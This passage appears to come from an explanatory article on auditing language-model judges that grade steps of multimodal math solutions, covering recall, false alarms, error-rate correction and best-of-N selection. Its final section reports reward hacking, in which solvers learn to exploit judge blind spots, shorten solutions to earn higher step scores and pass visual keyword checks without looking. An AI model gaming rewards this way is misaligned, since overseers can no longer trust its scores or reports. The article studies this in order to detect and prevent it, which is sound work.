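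**Checking one's own work.** GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to approve a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini approved 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. Gemini may be worse at spotting its own mistakes, or those mistakes may have been subtler, since GPT-5 also found them the hardest to catch. As judges, all three models caught errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three.

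Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model got right as a solver with the share it labelled correctly when judging its own solution. The second share was higher on most problems, which they take as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a judge that approves every step is right exactly where the solver was right, so its two shares are always equal. The result therefore shows that the models usually judge their own work better than a judge that approves everything, and it is weaker evidence that a judge needs less ability than a solver.

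In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. The model caught around 90% of the error steps. GPT-5 had caught 79% in a single run, but the figures are not directly comparable because combining runs this way raises both recall and false alarms. A search found no Hard2Verify scores for the leading models of late 2026.

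### Grading without a reference answer

ProJudgeBench makes grading easier by giving the judge the correct final answer. If the student's answer is different, the solution contains an error, and the judge only has to find it. Ai and colleagues did not test the judges without the correct answer, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

*MMErroR* gives a rough indication of how judges would perform without a reference answer. When judges weren't told that a solution was flawed, Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost five points and LLaMA-4-Maverick lost 21. Being told this gives a judge much the same information as seeing that the final answer doesn't match the reference, so removing the reference would probably also hurt weak judges most. The losses could be larger for all judges, because they would also have no answer to check their own solution against.

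Hard2Verify shows that strong judges can grade steps in text-only mathematics without a reference solution. The judges see only the problem and the numbered steps, while the people who labelled those steps also had the official solutions. VisualProcessBench also tests judges without a reference solution, but on problems with images, and even the best scores are much further from perfect. Because the two benchmarks use different measures and labelling rules, comparing them cannot show how much of the gap is due to the images.

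A user can measure the effect by having the judge grade the same labelled solutions twice, once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without. It helps to report results separately for solutions with right and wrong final answers. If recall on solutions with wrong final answers falls from 70% to 50% when the reference answer is hidden, then 20 points of recall depended on seeing that answer, and the judge will not have them on new problems. On solutions with right final answers, recall might rise, because the judge no longer sees a match that makes the solution look sound.

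### Rejecting a solution if any check finds an error

Majority voting discards rare objections, and pessimistic verification does the opposite. It runs several checks and rejects the solution if any of them finds an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared three ways of doing this:

- The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof.
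- The vertical version divides the proof into short passages and asks for a close check of each.
- The progressive version begins with the whole proof, then checks each half and each quarter, and stops when it finds an error.

The progressive version worked best for the compute it used, because it rejects obviously bad proofs early and reads only the rest closely. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 graded solutions to IMO-level problems, it raised the share of flawed proofs caught from about 66% to 82%, but also raised the share of sound proofs rejected from 8% to 15%. These verdicts are on whole proofs, so a user who needs step labels would have to match the objections to steps.

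If a single check catches an error with probability r and raises a false alarm with probability f, then at least one of n independent checks will catch the error with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ and raise a false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A judge that catches 40% of error steps and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones would, after eight such checks, catch 98% and wrongly flag 22%. That may be acceptable if people review the flags, but without that review the judge would reject many sound solutions.

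In practice, repeated checks are not independent, because a judge tends to miss the same things each time. Barkallah and colleagues found that repeating an ordinary check with GPT-5.5 on proofs of research problems hardly raised recall. The same is likely with images. If a judge reads the 50° angle in the triangle problem as 40° on every run, all eight runs will approve step 2. Checks by different models, or with the image enlarged, are more likely to disagree.

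Huang and colleagues also examined proofs that the human graders had accepted but the judge had rejected. They sorted the judge's objections into critical errors, minor faults and nonsense.

| Judge | Critical error | Minor fault | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger judges, 27 of the 50 apparent false alarms pointed to critical errors that the graders had missed. On problems this hard, a strong judge's measured false alarm rate may be higher than its true rate. This result makes Huang and colleagues' own method look better, but they published the cases so that others can check them. Whether the 15 minor faults also count as errors depends on how strictly the grader treats small, easily repaired gaps in a proof. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, nearly all the apparent false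 alarms were indeed false.

### Matching steps to a reference solution

If a full reference solution exists, a program can compare a model's steps with it, so no judge has to decide whether they are true. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) presents CRYSTAL, a set of 6,372 questions about images with an average of 11.6 reference steps each. Four open-source models were given the correct answers and wrote the steps, and a program merged steps with the same meaning. A fifth model and a human annotator then checked the result.

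To score a solution, a program turns every sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar each of the solution's steps is to each reference step. It matches steps whose similarity is at least 0.35, using each step only once. Precision is the share of the solution's steps that are matched, and recall is the share of reference steps that are matched.

A human annotator agreed with the program on 84 of 100 pairs, with a kappa of 0.534. In all 16 disagreements, the annotator rejected a pair that the program had matched. The program matched 53 pairs in the sample, so the annotator rejected 30% of its matches. Barrios and Jin deliberately included many borderline pairs, so this share should be lower in ordinary use.

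The bigger problem is that similar sentences can contradict each other. "Angle A is 40°" and "angle A is 50°" differ by one number, so the program might well match the misread step in the triangle problem to the correct reading. In the published scores, LLaVA-v1.6-7B answered only 25% of the questions correctly, yet 96% of its steps matched a reference step. Barrios and Jin conclude that such models write a few safe steps and leave out the rest, but the program may also have matched some wrong steps.

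This kind of matching is better at showing what a solution leaves out. GPT-5 had the highest answer accuracy, at 58%, but covered only 48% of the reference steps. Low coverage is still ambiguous, because a solver can skip steps it doesn't need. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that the references may not include every valid way to solve a problem.

*StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compares the results of steps, instead of their sentences, with a reference solution. The solver must box the result at the end of each step. A program checks whether the boxed numbers, formulas or short phrases match the reference results in order, and the reward for the steps is the share that match. This reward is zero if the final answer is wrong.

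In the triangle problem, a reference that contains "A = 50°" would expose the misreading in step 2 without anyone looking at the figure. But the faulty subtraction in step 4 would pass because its result, 70°, matches the reference. The method can also penalise correct steps. A solver could add 50° and 60° to get an exterior angle of 110°, then subtract that from 180°. If the reference doesn't include 110°, the addition earns no credit. Li and colleagues state that their reward measures agreement with a reference and does not establish that a derivation is valid.

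The references are uncertain because they come from VisualPRM's training data, where a step can count as correct if a single continuation from it reaches the right answer by luck. Training with the full method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL models by about four points on average, but no experiment measured the effect of step matching alone. Both this method and CRYSTAL's need a worked solution for every problem, so neither helps with unsolved problems.

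### Proof checkers

A proof checker can verify a proof without a reference solution. In Lean, the best-known proof checker, people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs in a programming language, and a program checks that every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. In 2026, Lean settled whether several major proofs found by AI were correct.

Ordinary solutions are hard to translate into formal proofs. In *FormalProofBench* (March 2026), the best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote formally verified proofs for 33.5% of graduate-level problems. Barkallah and colleagues wrote in May that formalising research mathematics could take experts months or years even with help from AI, partly because Lean's libraries lack many of the necessary definitions. AI systems have since formalised some major results much faster, but someone still has to confirm that the formal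 statement means the same as the original problem.

Lean also cannot interpret a figure. If someone enters the triangle problem in Lean with A = 40° and B = 60° as assumptions, Lean will reject C = 70°, which exposes the faulty subtraction in step 4. It will accept the misread 40° in step 2, because an assumption needs no proof. If someone enters the correct value, A = 50°, the solver's 40° will conflict with it, but that person has already read the figure correctly. For multimodal solutions, a proof checker can check the deductions, while the judge checks the claims about the image.

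Barkallah and colleagues borrow the structure of a formal proof but keep ordinary language. A model rewrites the solution as short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. It then checks each module separately, and a final call turns the objections into verdicts on the original steps. In one proof, an early result was that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero members had the same sign. With both statements in one module, the judge detected that the second was stronger than the first.

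Checking a solution in short modules helps most when the solution is long, because the judge never has to process the whole argument at once. On Hard2Verify, where solutions average nine steps, the method caught about as many errors as an ordinary prompt after eight runs, with 28% fewer false flags per proof. Its advantage was clearer on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a known error, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of those errors after eight runs. Papers are both longer and more advanced than competition proofs, and it is unclear which difference causes more of the misses.

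The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. A single run with modules caught 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for an ordinary prompt. In both cases, about three quarters of the flags were correct. The difference in errors caught is only about three, so it could be due to chance.

Barkallah and colleagues tested only mathematical proofs, but the format could also work for problems with images. Each reading of the figure would appear as a separate premise, which a person or another model could check without following the rest of the solution.

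### Steps on which experts disagree

Barkallah and colleagues selected the 16 proofs in that last test from an initial 39. They dropped those from one error-prone system, then any on which the referees did not all reach the same clear verdict. *MMErroR* similarly discarded chains whose error fitted more than one type. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but the scores then describe only cases that experts find clear.

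Chan and colleagues limited PRMBench-V to scientific problems because steps in mathematics or physics can usually be labelled right or wrong. They warn that the intermediate steps in creative writing or stories about real-world pictures have no single gold standard.

Even a simple question about a photograph can have reasoning steps that are hard to grade. One CRYSTAL question asks which way a dog is travelling. The reference steps include the direction of its head, the position of its leash, and motion blur as a sign of movement. Another person could answer from the dog's legs alone, or object that a moving camera also causes blur. People might all agree that the dog is going from left to right and still disagree about which steps support that conclusion.

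When steps are hard to check, a user can separate observations from interpretations. A judge can check "the leash extends from the left" against the picture, but "the blur suggests movement" calls for an opinion. If several people label each interpretation, the user can record the share who accept it instead of a single verdict.

The labels also limit how well any judge can score. If 80% of people would accept a step, two people chosen at random agree about it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A judge that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random person 80% of the time, and no judge can do better. A score of 75% on steps like this would be close to the best possible, but the same score on arithmetic would be poor.

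## Using the verdicts: audits, error rates and choosing among solutions

Once users have chosen a judge, they can audit it on a few hundred of their own hand-labelled steps to measure its recall on error steps and its false alarm rate. Together, these rates determine what the verdicts can be used for.

### Auditing the judge

An audit can follow this procedure:

1. Draw whole solutions at random from the solver's output and split them into steps exactly as in later use.
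2. Have a person label every step without seeing the judge's verdicts, and note the type of each error. For correct steps, the person notes what the step does, such as reading the image or calculating.
3. Run the judge with its final prompt, then compute recall for each type of error and the false alarm rate for each type of step.
4. If the judge gives scores, choose a threshold on half of the solutions and measure both rates on the other half.
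5. Repeat the audit when the judge, the prompt or the solver changes.

Correct steps need their own classification because false alarms occur only on them, and they have no error type. Labelling only the steps the judge flagged would save time, but it would reveal only how many flags are right, because the missed errors are all among the unflagged steps.

Auditing a judge on rare types of error requires labelling many steps. Fifty errors of one type are enough to estimate the judge's recall on that type to within about 14 percentage points. If 20% of steps are wrong and a quarter of the errors are misread images, finding fifty misread images requires labelling about 1,000 steps. A user who cares mainly about these errors can label extra steps that describe the figure, provided the user doesn't choose them using the judge's verdicts.

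The right threshold depends on how harmful missed errors are compared with false alarms. Suppose 200 of 1,000 steps are wrong. At one threshold, the judge has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10%, so it misses 80 errors and raises 80 false alarms. At a threshold that flags more steps, the rates are 80% and 25%, so it misses 40 errors and raises 200 false alarms. The second threshold avoids 40 misses but adds 120 false alarms, so it is better only if a missed error is more than three times as harmful as a false alarm.

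### Estimating the true error rate

The share of steps that a judge flags is usually not the share that is wrong. With a true error rate p, recall r and false alarm rate f, the flagged share is q = f + p(r − f). Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models as judges.

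For a judge with r = 0.60 and f = 0.10 that flags 20% of steps, the estimated error rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.20. The flagged share equals the true error rate here because the 80 missed errors per 1,000 steps cancel the 80 false alarms. The same judge would flag 12.5% of steps from a solver that gets 5% wrong, and only 30% from one that gets 40% wrong. Uncorrected shares therefore overstate the error rates of good solvers and understate those of bad ones.

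The correction fails for InternVL2.5-8B. The model's F1 scores on VisualProcessBench imply a recall of 13.5% and a false alarm rate of 12.7%. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, which is about one percentage point, so a one-point change in the flagged share moves the estimate by more than 100 points. Even when estimated from all 24,276 labelled steps in the benchmark, the difference has a standard error of about half a point, so it could be zero. The proof in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires only a nonzero difference, but a useful estimate needs a large one.

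Even when the judge is usable, the corrected estimate of the error rate can be less precise than an estimate from the hand labels alone. Suppose the audit covers 500 steps, 100 of them wrong, and the judge with r = 0.60 and f = 0.10 then grades 10,000 more. If steps are independent, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.2 points, while the error rate among the 500 hand-labelled steps has a standard error of only 1.8 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues likewise find that the correction beats human labels alone only for some combinations of r, f and p.

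A method called PPI++, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares with the correction, makes better use of such an audit. It starts from the error rate in the hand-labelled steps and adjusts it by

λ × (flagged share in the new steps − flagged share in the audit),

where λ depends on how closely verdicts follow labels and is about 0.5 in this example. If people found 22% of the audited steps wrong, and the judge flagged 21% of those steps and 20% of the new ones, the estimate is 22% − 0.5 points = 21.5%. The standard error falls to about 1.6 points, which makes the judge's 10,000 verdicts worth roughly 150 more hand labels.

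PPI++ needs labels for the solver being measured. The older correction can reuse labels from another solver, but only if the judge has the same recall and false alarm rate on both. Fiedler tested this with text-only questions and verdicts on whole answers. On biology questions, the recall and false alarm rate of the judge Mistral Large differed by 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but by only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. One comparison that used the same rates for both solvers ranked the worse solver higher with high confidence.

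The same reversal can happen with steps. Suppose solver A gets 20% of its steps wrong and solver B gets 30% wrong, but B's errors are subtler, so the judge catches 60% of A's errors and only 40% of B's. With a false alarm rate of 10% for both, the judge flags 20% of A's steps and 19% of B's. Correcting both figures with the recall and false alarm rate measured on A gives estimated error rates of 20% for A and 18% for B, which makes the worse solver look better. A new solver therefore needs a new audit, even if the judge has not changed.

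### How false alarms add up over a solution

A judge that rarely flags a correct step can still flag many correct solutions. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, a correct nine-step solution passes without a flag 63% of the time (0.95⁹). A correct solution of 21 steps, the average length in ProJudgeBench, passes 34% of the time. For 95% of correct nine-step solutions to pass, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than 0.6% of correct steps.

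Requiring two flags before rejecting a solution raises the pass rate for sound nine-step solutions from 63% to 93%. But if the judge catches 60% of errors, the rule also cuts the rejection rate for nine-step solutions with a single wrong step from 73% to 22%. The rule therefore makes sense only where flawed solutions usually contain more than one wrong step.

False alarms tend to cluster. VisualPRM-8B, for example, often wrongly flags the opening steps of hard problems. Because of this clustering, more solutions escape flags than if false alarms were independent, so counting how many sound solutions in the audit passed is more reliable than an estimate that assumes independence.

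### Choosing the best of several solutions

In best-of-N selection, a solver writes N solutions to a problem and the judge picks one. The judge only has to rank the solutions, so a high false alarm rate may do little harm if it affects them all equally, even if it would be too high for rejecting solutions.

Wang and colleagues had InternVL2.5-8B write eight solutions to each question in seven reasoning benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of the chosen solutions.

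| Method of choice | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 32.8 |
| Random choice among eight | 33.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B as prompted judge | 33.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B as prompted judge | 34.2 |
| Most common final answer | about 38.7 |
| VisualPRM, highest step score | 35.9 |
| VisualPRM, lowest step score | 40.4 |
| VisualPRM, average step score | 41.1 |

The prompted judges were hardly better than chance, whereas VisualPRM added eight points. The prompted judges approved most steps and gave most solutions similar scores, which left little basis for choosing among them.

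Most of that roughly eight-point gain is available without a judge. Self-consistency, which takes the most common final answer, scored about six points above a single solution and 2.4 points below VisualPRM. The fair measure of the judge's contribution is therefore 2.4 points.

The advantage over voting was smaller in a newer test. Qiao and colleagues had InternVL3-8B write 16 solutions per question on four benchmarks. Average accuracy was 51.8% with one solution, 54.3% with voting, 55.0% with an ordinary process reward model and 56.5% with their BayesianPRM. The ordinary model beat voting by three points on MathVerse but lost to it on MathVision and MMStar. Ong and colleagues found that their judges beat voting for smaller solvers but only matched it for Gemma 3 27B. However, voting requires answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for proofs or open-ended explanations.

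A judge also helps some solvers more than others. VisualPRM learned from solutions by InternVL2.5 models, and in the main results it raised InternVL2.5-8B's score by 8.4 points but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by only 3.7. On the MathVista benchmark, Wang and colleagues report a gain of 2.5 points for the Qwen model, but Ong and colleagues found that VisualPRM lowered accuracy by one or two points with Qwen and Gemma solvers.

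None of these gains proves that a judge recognises wrong steps. The experiments count a choice as right if its final answer is right, and judges trained on Monte Carlo labels also learn to predict whether the final answer will be right. In the triangle problem, choosing the solution with two cancelling errors would count as a success because it ends in 70°.

Giving the judge more solutions to choose from brings diminishing returns. In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), the judge URSA-8B-RM chose among solutions generated by URSA-8B, an 8-billion-parameter solver. Increasing the number of solutions from four to 32 raised accuracy on MathVerse by only 1.7 points, from 53.3% to 55.0%.

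A larger pool of solutions also gives the judge more chances to overrate a bad one and pick it. Wang and colleagues trained a second model to score whole solutions, and its choices were worse with 128 solutions than with 64. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that control robots. As the number of candidate actions grew from 5 to 50, the verifier's score for the chosen action kept rising while the action's real quality fell.

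### Combining step scores

To rank solutions with a step-level judge, each solution's step scores have to be combined into one number. Suppose the judge gives the four steps of the triangle solution 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.90, and gives every step of a sound solution 0.75. The averages are 0.76 and 0.75, so averaging picks the flawed solution. Comparing the lowest scores, 0.30 and 0.75, picks the sound one. But if the judge had wrongly given one of the sound solution's steps 0.20, comparing the lowest scores would have picked the flawed solution.

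In Wang and colleagues' experiment, averaging the step scores did slightly better than taking the lowest one, by 0.7 points. Taking the highest did much worse. Most solutions had an early step that scored close to 1, so the highest score hardly distinguished them.

Other experiments favour different rules. In *ViLBench*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) got the best results by averaging the scores of the last two or four steps, but this beat scoring the whole answer by only about half a point. Ong and colleagues asked their judge for a single score for the complete solution, which beat averaging by two to three points with their own judges but was about a point worse with VisualPRM. The rule is easy to change, so a user with labelled solutions can try several.

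Letting the judge choose each step as the solver writes is riskier than having it choose among finished solutions. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B served as both solver and step-by-step judge, accuracy was lower than with a single unguided solution on all four benchmarks that Ong and colleagues report. The same model improved accuracy when it chose among finished solutions. An early wrong choice affects every later step, and the step that looks best at the time may not lead to a correct answer.

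### Do better judges make better choices?

Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a judge's strict accuracy on PRMBench-V and the solver's accuracy when that judge chose among 16 solutions. The correlation was nearly the same for two solvers, Gemma 3 12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. This suggests that a step-level test can predict how useful a judge will be for choosing among solutions.

The correlation is based on only seven judges, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.98. The second solver adds little evidence, because the judges were the same. Three of the seven were Gemma models of different sizes and three were Qwen models, so the correlation may largely reflect big models doing better than small ones at both tasks. The selection questions also came from MMK12, one of the four collections behind PRMBench-V, and a user's own problems may be less similar to the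 benchmark.

Chan and colleagues also used the benchmark to improve selection. In their experiment, the judge scored each solution separately for the nine types of error, and the simplest rule averaged these scores. Their method, BR2-PRM, instead takes into account how reliable the judge is on each type. On solutions with known errors, it counts how often the judge gives each score s when an error of that type is present and when it is absent. If π is the share of solutions with the error, Bayes' rule gives

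P(no error | s) = P(s | no error)(1 − π) / [P(s | no error)(1 − π) + P(s | error)π].

BR2-PRM multiplies these probabilities over the nine types and picks the solution with the highest product.

For example, suppose 20% of solutions misread the image, and the judge gives a top score for image reading to 60% of the solutions that read it correctly and 50% of those that misread it. A top score then raises the probability that the image was read correctly from 80% to only 83%. Suppose 20% of solutions also contain a contradiction, and the judge gives a top score for consistency to 60% of consistent solutions but only 10% of contradictory ones. A top score then raises the probability that a solution is consistent from 80% to 96%. A judge that is poor at detecting misread images therefore has little influence on that part of the choice.

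BR2-PRM improved accuracy by up to 4.8% over plain averaging, and by 1.2% to 1.8% over a simpler method with fixed weights. The multiplication treats the nine types as independent, although one misreading can easily cause a contradiction later. Users could fit the method to their own solver by replacing the benchmark's counts with counts from an audit.

*ViLBench* gives less reason to expect a strong model to choose solutions well. Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 24 solutions per question on five benchmarks, and seven models, including GPT-4o, chose among them. GPT-4o was the best of the seven at solving the problems but a below-average judge, possibly because it overrated solutions. On two benchmarks, the correlations between a model's accuracy at solving problems and its success at choosing solutions by step scores were 0.00 and 0.12. These figures come from five models, too few to rule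 out a strong relationship.

The results are compatible with Chan and colleagues' correlation, because Tu and colleagues measured the judges' ability to solve problems, whereas PRMBench-V measures their ability to find errors. A user choosing a judge to select among solutions should therefore give more weight to error-finding scores than to problem-solving ones.

Step scores had no general advantage in *ViLBench* either. Whole-answer scores did better on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.3 points on average, while step scores did 1.7 points better on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. Tu and colleagues then collected 600 questions on which step scores had worked better. Step scores also did better on that set, by three points for GPT-4o's solutions, but the selection of questions favoured this result.

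The type of question mattered more than the scoring method. Selection raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.9% to about 62% on MathVerse questions that depend mainly on text, but lowered it from 51.0% to about 49% on those that depend mainly on the image. Sampling may explain part of the drop, because the baseline was GPT-4o's single most likely solution and the 24 alternatives were more random. Still, the pattern fits the judges' weakness at catching misread images, so it is worth checking whether selection helps at all before using it on questions with diagrams.

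### Verdicts as a training reward

When verdicts serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, training makes the solver more likely to produce highly scored solutions, whether the scores come from sound reasoning or from errors that the judge overlooks. Researchers call the second case reward hacking.

A judge can become less reliable during training even if the solver doesn't learn new ways to fool it. Suppose the judge catches 90% of calculation errors and 10% of misread images, and that 62.5% of the solver's errors are in calculation, so its overall recall is 60%. If training removes four fifths of the calculation errors and none of the misreadings, recall falls to 30%, because most of the remaining errors are of the kind the judge usually misses. If the solver's true error rate has halved from 20% to 10% and the false alarm rate is still 10%, the judge flags 12% of steps. A correction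 that assumes the old recall of 60% would then put the error rate at 4%.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* tested step scores as a reward for URSA-8B. One version added the average step score to the reward for a correct answer, and another gave every step its own score. Both led to lower test accuracy than rewarding the answer alone. The solutions also became shorter, with fewer steps. The researchers attribute the shortening to the judge's training labels, in which steps after a first error are nearly always wrong. The judge had learned to score late steps cautiously, so the solver could earn a higher reward by writing fewer of them.

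However, the judge remained good at choosing among solutions and locating errors throughout training. The researchers therefore stopped using the scores themselves and looked only for sharp drops between consecutive steps. The relative drop from step j to step j + 1 is

(rⱼ − rⱼ₊₁) / rⱼ.

A solution gets a reward of 0 if its answer is wrong and 1 if it is right. The reward for a right answer is reduced by a fixed penalty, γ, if the largest drop in its step scores reaches a set limit. In the triangle problem, the score falls 68% at step 2, from 0.95 to 0.30, so the solution could lose part of its reward even though its answer of 70° is correct. High step scores cannot raise the reward above 1, or above 0 for a wrong answer. Training with this rule raised URSA-8B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 54.7% to 58.2% and worked better than rewarding the answer alone.

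An unreliable image check can be worse than none. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The reward compared keywords in the response with a reference answer. When they added a keyword check for visual evidence, the share of responses that exploited the reward rose at every size, including from 25.5% to 27.7% at 2B and from 11.9% to 14.1% at 32B. A model could pass the check by naming objects without looking at them properly.

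In a separate experiment on charts, a multimodal model did the visual check, and the share fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual checks help if they are reliable, but the two experiments also differ in their task. The study also used the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the judge in training and as the standard for detecting exploitation, so some of the small improvement could come from solvers learning what that model accepts.

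The critic Perceval lowers the credit for false claims about the image instead of scoring the whole response. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* argues that this is harder to exploit. In its test, detected errors fell at first and then levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign of real improvement, reasoning that a solver learning to deceive the critic would have reduced detected errors further. But they could also level off after the solver had learned to avoid the errors the critic can detect, so human labels on a sample of solutions from late in training would be stronger evidence.

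In text-only training reported in *Reward Under Attack* (2026), solvers earned process rewards above 0.9 out of 1 on competition problems while getting fewer than 4% of them right. A rising reward therefore does not show that training is working.

An audit before training can give some warning. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a flaw only if the solver sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it, so the audit needs to measure both. During training, a person can label a fresh sample of steps at regular intervals. If the judge's scores keep rising but the error rate in the hand-labelled samples does not fall, it is time to stop training and change the reward.
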